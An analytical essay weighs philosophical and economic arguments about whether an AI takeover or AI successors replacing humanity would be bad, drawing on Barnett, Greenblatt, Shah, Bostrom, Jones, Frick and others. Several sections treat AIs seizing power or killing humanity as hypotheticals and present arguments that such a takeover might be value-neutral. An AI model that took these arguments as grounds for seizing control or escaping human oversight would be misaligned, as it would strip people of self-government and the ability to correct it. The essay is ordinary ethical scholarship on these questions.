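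In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he would accept AIs as humanity's successors on certain conditions. He suggests that if consciousness disappeared from the universe, the loss might be total. With luck, he says, consciousness is a basic feature of processing information, and anything smart enough to replace people will have it. He would also be more willing to accept AIs if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and he thinks modern AI is on track for that.

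### Carlsmith on otherness and control

Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in a series of essays from 2024. He finds parts of Hanson's criticism implausible, but thinks it points to a real discomfort that the fragility of value makes worse. If an AI that pushed slightly wrong goals to the extreme would create a worthless universe, then other people's goals are a problem too. If your neighbour's values would still differ a little from yours after long reflection, an all-powerful AI that served your neighbour perfectly might create a universe that you would find nearly worthless.

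One response is that all humans would agree if they thought long enough. A commenter defending the view in Soares and Bensinger's essay predicted that working out what the commenter would ultimately want would give the same answers as doing so for all humans, partly because the commenter would want everyone else's wishes to count. If that held for everybody, an AI that served one person's considered wishes would serve everyone's, but nobody has much evidence that this is true.

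Pessimists could instead reply that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. Values that nearly match ours would then be good enough, but some AIs might have such values too, so this reply, like the first, weakens the pessimists' case.

Carlsmith still urges caution. He retells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears and treated them with great tenderness until one killed him. Being gentle to an unfamiliar mind doesn't make it gentle in return, and people can be open to what an AI might be while remembering that it might be dangerous. He also thinks people should be nicer than a paperclip maximiser, not just have better taste in what to fill the universe with. Decent people respect boundaries and leave room for others whose goals they don't share. Humans who seized every galaxy for their favourite use would neglect that part of their values.

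One way to leave room is to divide up space. An essay in Forethought's newsletter suggests a deal in which present human values govern the region around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. The proposal is meant for AIs that pursue what is good, and they might well agree to it. An AI that already controlled everything and cared about neither human values nor what is good would have little reason to agree.

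### Pressman's graded view

Pressman separates seven kinds of "doom", from people feeling useless beside machines to AIs torturing them. In two of these, AIs kill everyone, but he values the results very differently. If the AIs were curious beings who had learned from human culture and had drives like ours, he thinks their universe might achieve about 70% of its possible value, though bringing this about on purpose would be an atrocity. A universe run by a paperclip maximiser would achieve none of that value. Even the 70% outcome would not meet Christiano's test for a good successor.

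Pressman describes valuable successors in terms borrowed from Yudkowsky, as conscious beings who care about each other and have fun. He breaks this description into parts to estimate how likely such successors are.

| Quality | Pressman's probability |
|---|---|
| The AIs are conscious | 80% |
| There are separate AIs to care about each other | 90% |
| They care about each other, if they want to have fun | 99% |
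| They get bored | 90% |
| They don't just tamper with their own reward signal | 80% |
| They keep actively learning | 90% |

The product is about 46%, which he lowers to a third because the list is incomplete. He then multiplies the chances that each quality is missing and gets a one in 2.5 million chance of the classic paperclip scenario.

That second figure is the chance that all six qualities are missing, while Yudkowsky argues that losing one could be enough. Pressman's numbers imply a 54% chance that at least one is missing. The multiplication also treats the failures as independent, though an AI with a crude enough goal might lack most of these qualities at once. Pressman advises taking his numbers seriously but not literally, and the tiny one deserves less weight than the others.

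He uses the distinction to choose between two buttons. The first stands for a 30-year pause in AI development, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The second stands for going ahead, with a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone and settle the universe. He would press the second if the AIs were successors worth 70%, and the first if they were paperclip maximisers.

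His numbers don't support that switch. Suppose the future is worth 1 if neither disaster happens and close to 0 after the nuclear war. Pausing then loses 15% of the expected value. Going ahead loses 10% × 30% = 3% with the good successors and 10% with the paperclip maximisers, so it is better than pausing in both cases. It also kills fewer people in expectation.

If takeover were more likely, the choice between pausing and going ahead would depend on the successors' values. With Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover and Pressman's assumption that the AIs kill everyone, going ahead now has an expected loss of 10.5% if the successors are worth 70%, which is still better than pausing. If they are paperclip maximisers, the expected loss is 35%, which is much worse than pausing. If there is a one-third chance of the good successors and the rest are worthless, the expected loss is about 27%, and Pressman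 should press the button for the pause.

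## Totalist arguments about a universe settled by AIs

Totalists have more reason than anyone to ask what AIs would do with the galaxies, because most possible well-being lies in the distant future.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much that might be. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. With very advanced technology, a civilisation could use the energy of each star to run about 10^42 computing operations per second. He put the processing power of a human brain at about 10^17 operations per second or less. If simulated people can have experiences like ours, the supercluster could support

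10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

of them at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. For anyone who doubts that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also tried a figure of ten billion biological humans per star. The cost is then still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should focus on reducing existential risk rather than on developing technology as fast as possible, and he sums this up in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down their settlement by only years or decades, so whether anyone settles them at all matters far more than when. If a civilisation could use the stars for a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth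 a delay of at least ten million years, which is 1% of that time.

Ordinary disasters are very small on this scale. A war that killed a hundred million people would mean the loss of as many lives as a delay of about a hundred-thousandth of a second, even on the estimate that excludes simulated people. The war would matter much more to a totalist if it also made civilisation less likely to recover and spread.

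Bostrom points out that the argument also works for people who value things other than happiness, such as friendship, character or beauty, as long as they add these up across lives and don't heavily discount the future.

### What an asteroid leaves behind

In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" refers to the value lost through delay. Writers now usually use the term for the value lost if expansion fails or is flawed, according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). One of the entry's examples is an asteroid that suddenly wipes out humanity.

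Matthew Barnett thinks it is a mistake to treat AI takeover like an asteroid that kills everyone. The asteroid leaves space empty, at least until aliens arrive, but a takeover leaves a technological civilisation that may go on to settle it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that people who apply Bostrom's argument to AI are confusing existential risk, which Bostrom defined in species-neutral terms, with the risk of "human replacement by another form of life".

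If V(humans) is the value of a universe that humans control and V(AIs) is the value of one that AIs have taken over, the long-term losses are:

- asteroid: V(humans) − 0
- takeover: V(humans) − V(AIs).

A totalist who treats the two disasters as equally bad assumes that V(AIs) is about zero. Barnett is right that this assumption needs an argument.

Some AI disasters, such as an AI-designed virus that kills everyone, would leave no civilisation behind. One reader of Barnett's post imagined a language model in a nuclear command system causing billions of deaths and a massive technological setback. Such a model might be incapable of settling a galaxy.

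*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* divides views about human extinction into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. Further-loss views also count the loss of what would have come afterwards, and pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Bostrom's argument is a further-loss view. But if AIs would do as much good with the galaxies as humans would, a totalist has no further loss to count when AI causes the extinction, and the remaining harm is mostly to the people who die.

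### Barnett's argument

Barnett's 2024 case that totalists have little reason to care about alignment can be set out as follows:

1. Totalism is impartial. It counts satisfied preferences or happy experiences equally, whether they belong to humans or AIs.
2. Unaligned AIs may well be conscious, so their lives can go well or badly.
3. Developers train AIs largely on human data, so even unaligned AIs are unlikely to have random values. They will probably share many human moral concepts.
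4. Most humans aren't utilitarians. If they keep control, they will mainly spend their resources on themselves, and some of their moral beliefs conflict with totalism.
5. So it is unclear whether humans or unaligned AIs would create more well-being, and for a totalist the value of aligning AI is roughly neutral.

Barnett thinks an AI's goals can matter even if they seem pointless. He doesn't see why a person's desire for a luxury watch is worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip. A utilitarian cares about the satisfaction somebody gets from the watch or the paperclip, and a civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers might get a great deal.

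In the discussion under his post, Barnett gave a probability of more than 30%, and maybe more than 40%, that alignment work is harmful by totalist standards. He supports the work anyway because it could benefit people alive now.

A totalist has to accept that AI well-being counts as much as human well-being, but it doesn't follow that a universe run by AIs would be as good as one run by humans. Ryan Greenblatt argued in the same discussion that two agents could both try to create good experiences and still disagree about which are best. By one agent's standards, the other might easily produce only a hundredth as much good with the same computing power. The totalist argument therefore also requires showing that AIs would do about as well as humans.

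### Whether the AIs would feel anything

Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. His main evidence is octopuses, which many people think are conscious (he mentions his Twitter followers). Their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so if octopuses are conscious, consciousness evolved at least twice, in brains with almost no structures in common. Barnett also notes that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information and don't require biology. On global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information that it makes available to all its parts at once, which a machine could do.

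Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that octopuses and humans are both products of evolution, which had to work under constraints that AI developers don't face. An animal's brain thinks and learns at the same time, and pleasure and pain may be part of how it learns. In current AI training, an algorithm adjusts the network from outside. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input, so Shah doesn't think the network can experience the reward. He gave something like this explanation about a 20% chance of being right, a number he called very made up.

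Even a large doubt about whether AIs would be conscious may not matter much to the comparison. Barnett considers an opponent who is certain that humans are conscious but only 70% sure that unaligned AIs would be. That doubt removes 30% of the AIs' expected value, but they could more than make up for it by packing more well-being into each unit of matter and energy. This is plausible because designers can make artificial minds far more compact than brains.

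This is a good reply to anyone whose whole case for human control rests on doubts about AI consciousness. But humans who kept control could also run compact, happy minds. And because aligned and unaligned AIs would come from similar training, if one kind is conscious on a given theory, the other probably is too. Human and AI control would differ in who decides which minds to create, and in whether they care if those minds feel anything.

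### How unaligned is "unaligned"?

Like Pressman, Barnett concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. He still expects its preferences to be fairly close to those in its training data. In 2024, he guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person. Greenblatt expects current training to produce AIs with messed-up, complex and specific values, which might leave out things people care about.

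Part of this disagreement came from the word "unaligned". Late in the discussion, Barnett explained that he meant any AI that doesn't share the preferences of its creator or user, including one that a company has trained to be helpful in the usual way. He compared such AIs to employees, who don't want exactly what their employer wants but are typically docile and fit in with the surrounding culture. Shah had already said that if Barnett meant AIs like that, he might well agree, and would count that as being "pretty successful with alignment".

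A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that if an AI takes over, its training has probably gone badly wrong. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* makes the same point, but adds that developers might give an AI good values and still fail to make it averse to seizing power to pursue them.

The same reasoning applies to people. Those willing to seize control of the world are likely to be less moral than average, and Forethought adds that they may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for AIs. If preventing an AI takeover would only let a dictator control the galaxies instead, a totalist has much less to gain from preventing it.

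The point about human training data is more convincing for the imperfect but obedient AIs Barnett had in mind than for AIs that seize power. His argument could be right about ordinary alignment research without showing that takeover is neutral.

### The minority who aim at the good

Barnett has plenty of evidence that most people aren't totalists. They have fewer children as they grow richer. Apart from having children, their most common reason for bringing conscious creatures into existence is to use them, for example as meat. They also want to leave nature alone, whereas a strict totalist might cover protected land with datacentres full of happy AIs. If alignment works, Barnett expects the people alive at the time to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. A small, very rich human population might then produce less total well-being than a vast number of AIs with fewer resources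 each.

Greenblatt's main objection is that nearly all the value will come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it. Selfishness would reduce the value of both futures, so the comparison between them depends on how large the altruistic minority is in each and what it wants.

On Bostrom's figures, a minority could account for almost all the well-being in a settled universe. Suppose ten billion selfish people share the Virgo Supercluster and each enjoys as much well-being as a million ordinary lives, for a total of 10^16 lives' worth. If they leave a thousandth of the computing power to somebody who wants to fill it with good lives, that person can support 10^35 such lives at once.

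Barnett replied that happiness counts equally whether people create it for themselves or for others. That is true under totalism, but the amount of happiness also matters. If one person could turn a whole galaxy's computing power into correspondingly intense bliss, selfish spending might create as much value as altruism. Bostrom had left open how far extra resources would keep improving a person's life. Greenblatt thinks ten billion humans would be a radically inefficient way to produce value, and this seems more likely than not, since someone who wants a nice life doesn't particularly need a galaxy's resources.

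Altruists might even get more than their share of computation. Greenblatt imagines that 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to use vast amounts of computation to do good, while the other 90% compete for status by bidding up the price of land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The altruists then buy most of the computation cheaply. He also expects people to get much smarter and to reconsider their values over very long periods, so their present behaviour is a poor guide to what they will eventually want.

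Barnett finds this too optimistic about humans. He thinks committed utilitarians are somewhat rare even among effective altruists, and that people who expect humans to grow kinder with wealth, or to agree after long reflection, mostly ignore how humans behave. He has a point, particularly about agreement. But Greenblatt's argument requires only a small group of altruists with secure property, which is a much weaker assumption than that most people will be kind.

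### Are humans likelier to have such a minority?

Shah used a simple model to argue that they are. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that fit humanity's moral concepts, and utilitarianism is one of them. Suppose humans hold a thousand of these in equal shares, including utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity would give utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. If an unaligned AI instead has a thousand values drawn at random from the million, there is a one in a thousand chance that utilitarianism is among them. The expected weight is

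0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

so aligned AI is a thousand times better for a utilitarian.

The model's result depends on treating AI values as a random draw. If there were a 50% chance that AIs would have utilitarian values at all, with the same weight as before, human control would be only twice as good. Barnett thinks the draw is far from random. Many civilisations might come up with pyramids because pyramids are simple, and creating lots of good experiences is also a fairly simple aim. Since humans aren't unusually devoted to that aim, he sees no reason to expect AIs to be less devoted to it.

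Shah answered that humans didn't become utilitarians just because the idea is simple. They feel pleasure and pain, and they have empathy, which AIs may lack. Barnett noted that, anecdotally, explicit utilitarianism seems more common among autistic people, who on average share others' feelings less readily. Shah didn't think a pattern among humans, almost all of whom have some empathy, could show much about minds that may have none. He also argued that several of Barnett's arguments could be reversed. If AIs might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, they might equally lack the ones that support it.

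Much like Hanson, Barnett asked why this worry didn't also apply to future humans, since utilitarianism barely existed five hundred years ago. Shah accepted that it would be bad if his descendants came to believe in war and slavery. But he expected to have more in common with them than with an unaligned AI, because they would share much more of his background.

Greenblatt put rough numbers on his own view. Compared with a universe used according to values he would endorse after long reflection, he guessed that human control would lose a factor of 5 to 20 and control by unaligned AIs a factor of 20 to 100. The middle of the first range, on a scale of ratios, is 10, and the middle of the second is about 45. That makes an AI-controlled universe worth

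10 ÷ 45 ≈ 22%

of a human-controlled one, close to Christiano's guess of about 25% for what unaligned AIs would recover. The ranges meet at 20, so at one extreme there is no difference. By these guesses, human control also wastes 80% to 95% of the possible value, far more than the further loss from takeover.

Greenblatt didn't claim to have made a strong case. He called the existing arguments for preferring human control relatively weak, and found it embarrassing that people who work on AI risk for the sake of the long-term future hadn't written better ones. Shah's argument about empathy is stronger than Barnett's, but neither had evidence about the values of an AI able to take over.

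### When "roughly neutral" is not neutral enough

A totalist who maximises expected value doesn't need a strong case. Barnett told Shah that someone who was 60% confident that AIs would be less utilitarian than humans would still be broadly in agreement with him. Suppose the human universe is worth 1, and that there is a 60% chance the AI universe would be worth 0.5 and a 40% chance it would be worth 1.5. Its expected value is

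0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9.

Even if a universe settled by AIs is worth only a tenth less than one settled by humans, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.1, or a thousandth, of the human universe's value. If the stars are usable for a billion years, that gain equals the loss from a million years of delay. This is a tenth of the delay that Bostrom's original argument would justify, but his conclusion still holds because a million years is far longer than any delay people could realistically cause.

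This reasoning is uncomfortable because it works just as well in reverse. If the totalist swaps the 60% and the 40%, takeover becomes the better outcome in expectation, and making it one percentage point more likely is worth a million-year delay. Few people would act on such a small change in a guess about alien minds. Barnett sensibly warned against making hugely consequential decisions on weak intuitions. But this is an objection to maximising expected value with poorly supported probabilities, and it counts against Bostrom's maxim as much as against Barnett's critics.

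### Keeping the choice open

A reader called calebp thought totalists should support alignment, and perhaps a pause, because humans who keep control can still hand over the galaxies to AIs later. Christiano prefers an aligned AI to a good successor for much the same reason. This reasoning relies on option value, the benefit of delaying an irreversible choice until more is known.

Suppose an AI universe is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0, while a human one is worth 1. A takeover now is then worth 1 in expectation, the same as human control. But suppose humans who keep control have a probability q of finding out which kind of AI they have, and hand over only to the good kind. Human control is now worth

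0.5 × [q × 2 + (1 − q) × 1] + 0.5 × 1 = 1 + 0.5q.

With q at 10%, keeping control is worth 1.05. The benefit disappears only if q is zero, but it could become a loss if humans were likely to hand control to the bad kind of AI by mistake.

Barnett objected that this treats the values of the human species as special. He argued that delay isn't neutral, because everyone alive now will be replaced either way. They can die of old age and leave the world to the next generation, or they can build AIs, risk being replaced by them, and perhaps live much longer. Greenblatt said more precisely, and Barnett agreed, that the option is valuable only to the extent that humanity will share the totalist's view and choose reasonably. In the formula, Barnett's pessimism about humans corresponds to a low q.

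That shrinks the benefit of waiting without removing it. The next generation can still decide to hand the galaxies to AIs, but AIs that have taken over would never have to reconsider. Barnett makes a serious point that the current generation would die because of the delay, but a totalist would give those lives little weight beside a 5% improvement in everything that comes later. A charter that permanently banned artificial minds would be a bigger problem, because it would reduce q to zero while humans were still in charge.

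Another reader thought the option worth preserving had little to do with the human species. Humans are the only known example of an advanced technological civilisation, and they may be close to a great evolutionary change. A weak or badly made AI could kill them, or lock in bad values, before better successors existed. So someone who looks forward to an AI civilisation would have a reason to be careful about the first AIs.

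Greenblatt also wondered why Barnett wasn't more enthusiastic about a designed successor. If humans would waste most of the galaxies on themselves and unaligned AIs would do no better, humanity could do far more good by willingly handing over to an AI with moral views that most people found reasonable. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* similarly argues that if people can create artificial beings with better lives, with comparatively little sacrifice, they should engineer humanity's extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings. The argument assumes that people can give the new beings whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. Anyone with that much control over an AI's mind has solved most of the alignment problem, so even the totalist case for replacing humanity is a reason to work on alignment.

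### Pleasure or satisfied preferences

Totalists also disagree about what well-being is. Hedonists think it consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, while preference utilitarians think it consists of getting what one wants. Barnett argues that preference utilitarians needn't care much whether an AI is conscious, as long as it has preferences. Hedonists must care, because an AI without consciousness feels no pleasure.

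| What the AIs are like | Value for a hedonist | Value for a preference utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, numerous, and happy when they reach their goals | Very high | Very high |
| Conscious, but reaching their goals brings them no pleasure | About zero, or negative if they suffer | High, if there are many of them |
| Not conscious, numerous, and successful | Zero | High, or zero if only conscious beings' preferences count |
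| One unconscious AI that fills space with paperclips | Zero | Very low, since only one being gets what it wants |
| Not conscious, but they deliberately create happy people | Very high | Very high, if those people get what they want |
| A few satisfied rulers and a vast conscious workforce that is miserable and wants to stop | Strongly negative | Strongly negative |

The paperclip case shows that preference utilitarians can't assume that an AI's success is good. If one AI wants as many paperclips as possible, turning another million galaxies into paperclips doesn't add a million satisfied beings. Much of the AI's machinery may be too simple to want anything. Preference utilitarians have to decide how to weigh one enormous desire against many small ones, and few of the usual examples settle this.

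Greenblatt suspects that current training makes AIs want to cause particular outcomes and gives them no preferences about their own experiences. Hedonists should find this worrying even if they are confident that AIs will be conscious, since such AIs would have no reason to use the galaxies to make themselves happy, and any pleasure would be a by-product of their work. Another reader of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, and thought that fear and stress might be useful to them as they worked.

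## Human-centred arguments about death, survival and self-government

A takeover could kill the people now alive, cause human extinction, or leave people alive but no longer in charge of their own affairs. Human-centred views differ over which of these losses matters most, and each loss is a reason to judge a different set of outcomes bad.

| Outcome | Do living people die early? | Does humanity end? | Do people lose self-government? |
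|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIs kill most people and leave the rest to run their own affairs on a reserve | Yes | No | Not the survivors |
| Everyone freely decides to have no children | No | Yes | No |
| AIs rule and humans live comfortably | No | No | Yes |
| Humans stay in charge and leave most galaxies idle | No | No | No, unless they bind their descendants |

### The deaths of people now alive

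The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make living people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. She tested these reasons against contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individual people can reject a principle, and only because of how it would affect them. People who never exist have no such grounds, and civilisation is not a person, so under contractualism only the suffering, deaths and trauma of living people could make extinction wrong.

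On this contractualist view, AIs that killed everyone would commit an enormous wrong against eight billion people, but the end of the species would not add to that wrong. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* calls this kind of position an equivalence view. It implies that if everyone chose to have no children and lived out a contented life, nobody would have a complaint. Other philosophers reply that nothing in contractualism itself rules out complaints from people who never get to exist. If they are right, a contractualist could have a further reason to prevent extinction.

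Caring only about living people can favour building AI sooner, even though it might seem to call for great caution. Living people will die anyway, most of them within decades, and AI might make their lives much richer and longer before then.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Chad Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but every year of using it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. He made up the 1% for illustration. People should keep using the AI until

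value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the left-hand side starts at $250,000 ÷ $40,000, or about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly money loses its value. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The ratio then reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. Over that time the chance of extinction is

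1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%.

Under log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in exchange for a two-in-three chance that everyone becomes 55 times richer. For comparison, SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* notes that American income per person doubled over the past 40 years.

Economists measure this kind of risk aversion with a number, γ, which is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2 or more, money can improve a life only up to a limit. When γ is 2, the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, so people should stop using the AI after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, they should accept a total risk of only 2%. The result for log utility is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, the right-hand side of the equation is 5, which is already below 6, so nobody should use the AI at all.

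In a later set of slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk-averse. If so, the people building AI may accept a gamble that most people exposed to it would refuse.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Longer lives change how much risk is worth taking, and the table gives the highest such risk.

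| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

People with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept only a small risk of extinction even for infinite wealth, but they would accept more than a one-in-four chance of it for a doubled lifespan. As Jones puts it, longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk. More money adds little for someone who already has plenty, whereas extra years directly offset a chance of losing the years they have.

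Barnett uses the model to argue that delaying AI is probably bad for people alive now if the chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, is below one in three. That threshold applies under log utility. For more cautious people, it is roughly right only if AI also doubles their lifespans. Barnett compares the gamble to driving, which most people accept despite a lifetime risk of more than 1% of dying in a car. He answers the objection that longer lives are speculative by saying that extinction is speculative too, and that both would require very powerful AI. But an AI could help someone design a lethal virus without being able to cure ageing, so the dangers may well arrive before the benefits.

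Jones's model includes everyone born later as well as people alive now. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate. It rises partly because longer lives mean more people alive at any one time, a benefit that doesn't count on a strict person-affecting view.

### Bostrom's risky operation

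Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, keeps strictly to the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

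Any risk below about 97% passes this test. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be one in three.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during the operation but will die before long without it. He thinks it is a mistake to compare it to Russian roulette.

Such a patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Let p be the risk from launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is then

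t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk today is 20%. If safety work cuts it by a hundredth of its value each year, people should launch at once, because waiting gains them almost nothing. If it cuts the risk by a tenth each year, they should wait about eight months. If it halves the risk every year, they should wait two and a half years and launch with a risk of about 3%.

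In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until the AI exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can then test the real system. He warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. People who are old, sick or poor gain most from an early launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose.

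In 2003, Bostrom argued for accepting very long delays by counting everyone who might ever live. If future generations are excluded, even a ten-year delay is a large loss.

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately. He accounts for this with a risk-aversion parameter, γ, of 0.26, applied to years of life instead of money. This is enough to make someone refuse the coin toss, but applied directly to the two lifespans, it lowers the 97% cutoff only to about 93%. People who think that years beyond about seventy add little to a life would want to wait much longer. Bostrom suspects that they are judging those years by old age as it is now, with its pain and loneliness.

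A more serious problem comes from a footnote where he lets x also stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that the model would then justify a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, because 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, which is more than 40. The gamble at least raises each person's own life expectancy if everyone faces the same odds, but if the planners know in advance who will survive, they are sacrificing nearly everyone for a few. Average life expectancy therefore can't be all that matters, even to someone who cares only about people now alive.

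In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible ethics, and agrees that people care about things his calculation leaves out, such as whether the world ends.

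### What would end with humanity

Everyone now alive could die within a normal lifespan without humanity going extinct. Barnett concludes that extinction through AI would not be far worse than those ordinary deaths spread over several decades. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, starts from the same fact but uses it to look for what people mind about extinction besides the deaths themselves. The key difference seems to be that when people die in the ordinary way, others outlive them.

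Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two explanations of why humanity's survival matters. The totalist explanation is that it is better if more happy lives are lived. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth caring about for its own sake, as people care about natural wonders or great works of art. Frick favours the second. The right response to something with final value is to preserve it, and there is no need to make as much of it as possible. Someone who loves the Welsh language wants it to survive but doesn't need it to have a trillion speakers.

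Frick objects to extinction even when it is painless and voluntary, whereas Finneron-Burns's contractualism permits it in that case. Frick's account gives no reason to fill the galaxies with people. It also implies that a takeover that leaves a few thousand people alive on a reserve is very different from one that kills everyone, although the death tolls are almost the same.

One way to deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic is to claim that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, and Thorstad cites Frick in support of this claim. But Frick can accept it and still think extinction terrible, because his reason for preventing extinction doesn't depend on how many people would have lived.

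The claim that adding happy people is neutral has its own problem, which the philosopher John Broome called greediness. Neutrality seems to cancel out harms, so that an event that hurts some people and adds others is neutral overall. On this view, if AIs killed eight billion people and filled the galaxy with happy machines, they would have done nothing bad on balance, which few people who care about the living could accept.

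It is also unclear what has to survive. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all living humans. They seem to treat it more like a corporate entity that is independent of its members, as a company can outlast its founders. If humanity is like that, AIs that took up human languages, sciences and arts might count as new members, and humanity could outlast the last human being. If humanity is a biological species, even the best possible successors would replace it rather than continue it.

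The philosopher Samuel Scheffler connects extinction to what people do with their lives now. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another case, everyone becomes infertile, and the population grows old and disappears without anyone dying early. Scheffler expects that many people would become discouraged. Someone looking for a cancer treatment fifty years away would have an obvious reason to stop, but someone writing a novel or keeping up a religious tradition might have a reason to stop too. He concludes that much of what people value depends on strangers who have not been born yet.

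If Scheffler is right, extinction is bad for people alive today, and a person-affecting view should count this too. The loss is greatest when people see extinction coming. If AIs killed everyone within an hour, nobody would live through years of pointlessness, though much work would be wasted. AI successors could continue some of that work, such as finishing a proof or looking after a library, but they couldn't continue anyone's family.

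Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to shift eventually in favour of hastening extinction. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict, because the totalist case for making way for something better would be correct, but they would still owe it to one another to carry on.

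### Is it speciesist to want humanity to survive?

Barnett calls the wish to preserve humanity for its own sake "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist. He objects that it favours one species as such, so it rules out, even in principle, an equally valuable AI civilisation. He adds that a preservationist would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, and let billions of people die early, to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

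Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, summarises his view as the claim that humans as such have a claim on our care that other animals lack. On this view, being told that a human being is in a burning building is by itself a reason to help. Williams thought that humans matter to us, and he didn't think that anything matters to the universe.

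Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without humans. He thought that even if an impartial observer might agree with them, one question would remain: "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post defending animal experiments, uses the question for aliens who simply attack, which makes it easy to answer. The question is much harder to answer for Williams's aliens, who are more like the AI successors that some people hope for.

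Peter Singer replied that people usually ask which side someone is on during wars and ethnic conflicts, to make doubt look like treason. Jeff McMahan had assumed that Williams must have good arguments against McMahan's own views about animals, but in the reminiscence *Bernard Williams* he calls the essay "a profound disappointment". Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends the essay, partly against Julian Savulescu's complaints that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism.

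Barnett's objection is easier to answer with Frick's idea than with Williams's question. Mogensen describes a family of views on which people should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. If someone burned a Vermeer and hung an equally good new painting in its place, the world would still have lost something. The principle isn't specific to humans, so once an AI civilisation existed, destroying it and replacing it with an equally good human one would be just as wrong. A preservationist can therefore agree with Barnett that AIs might be as valuable as humans.

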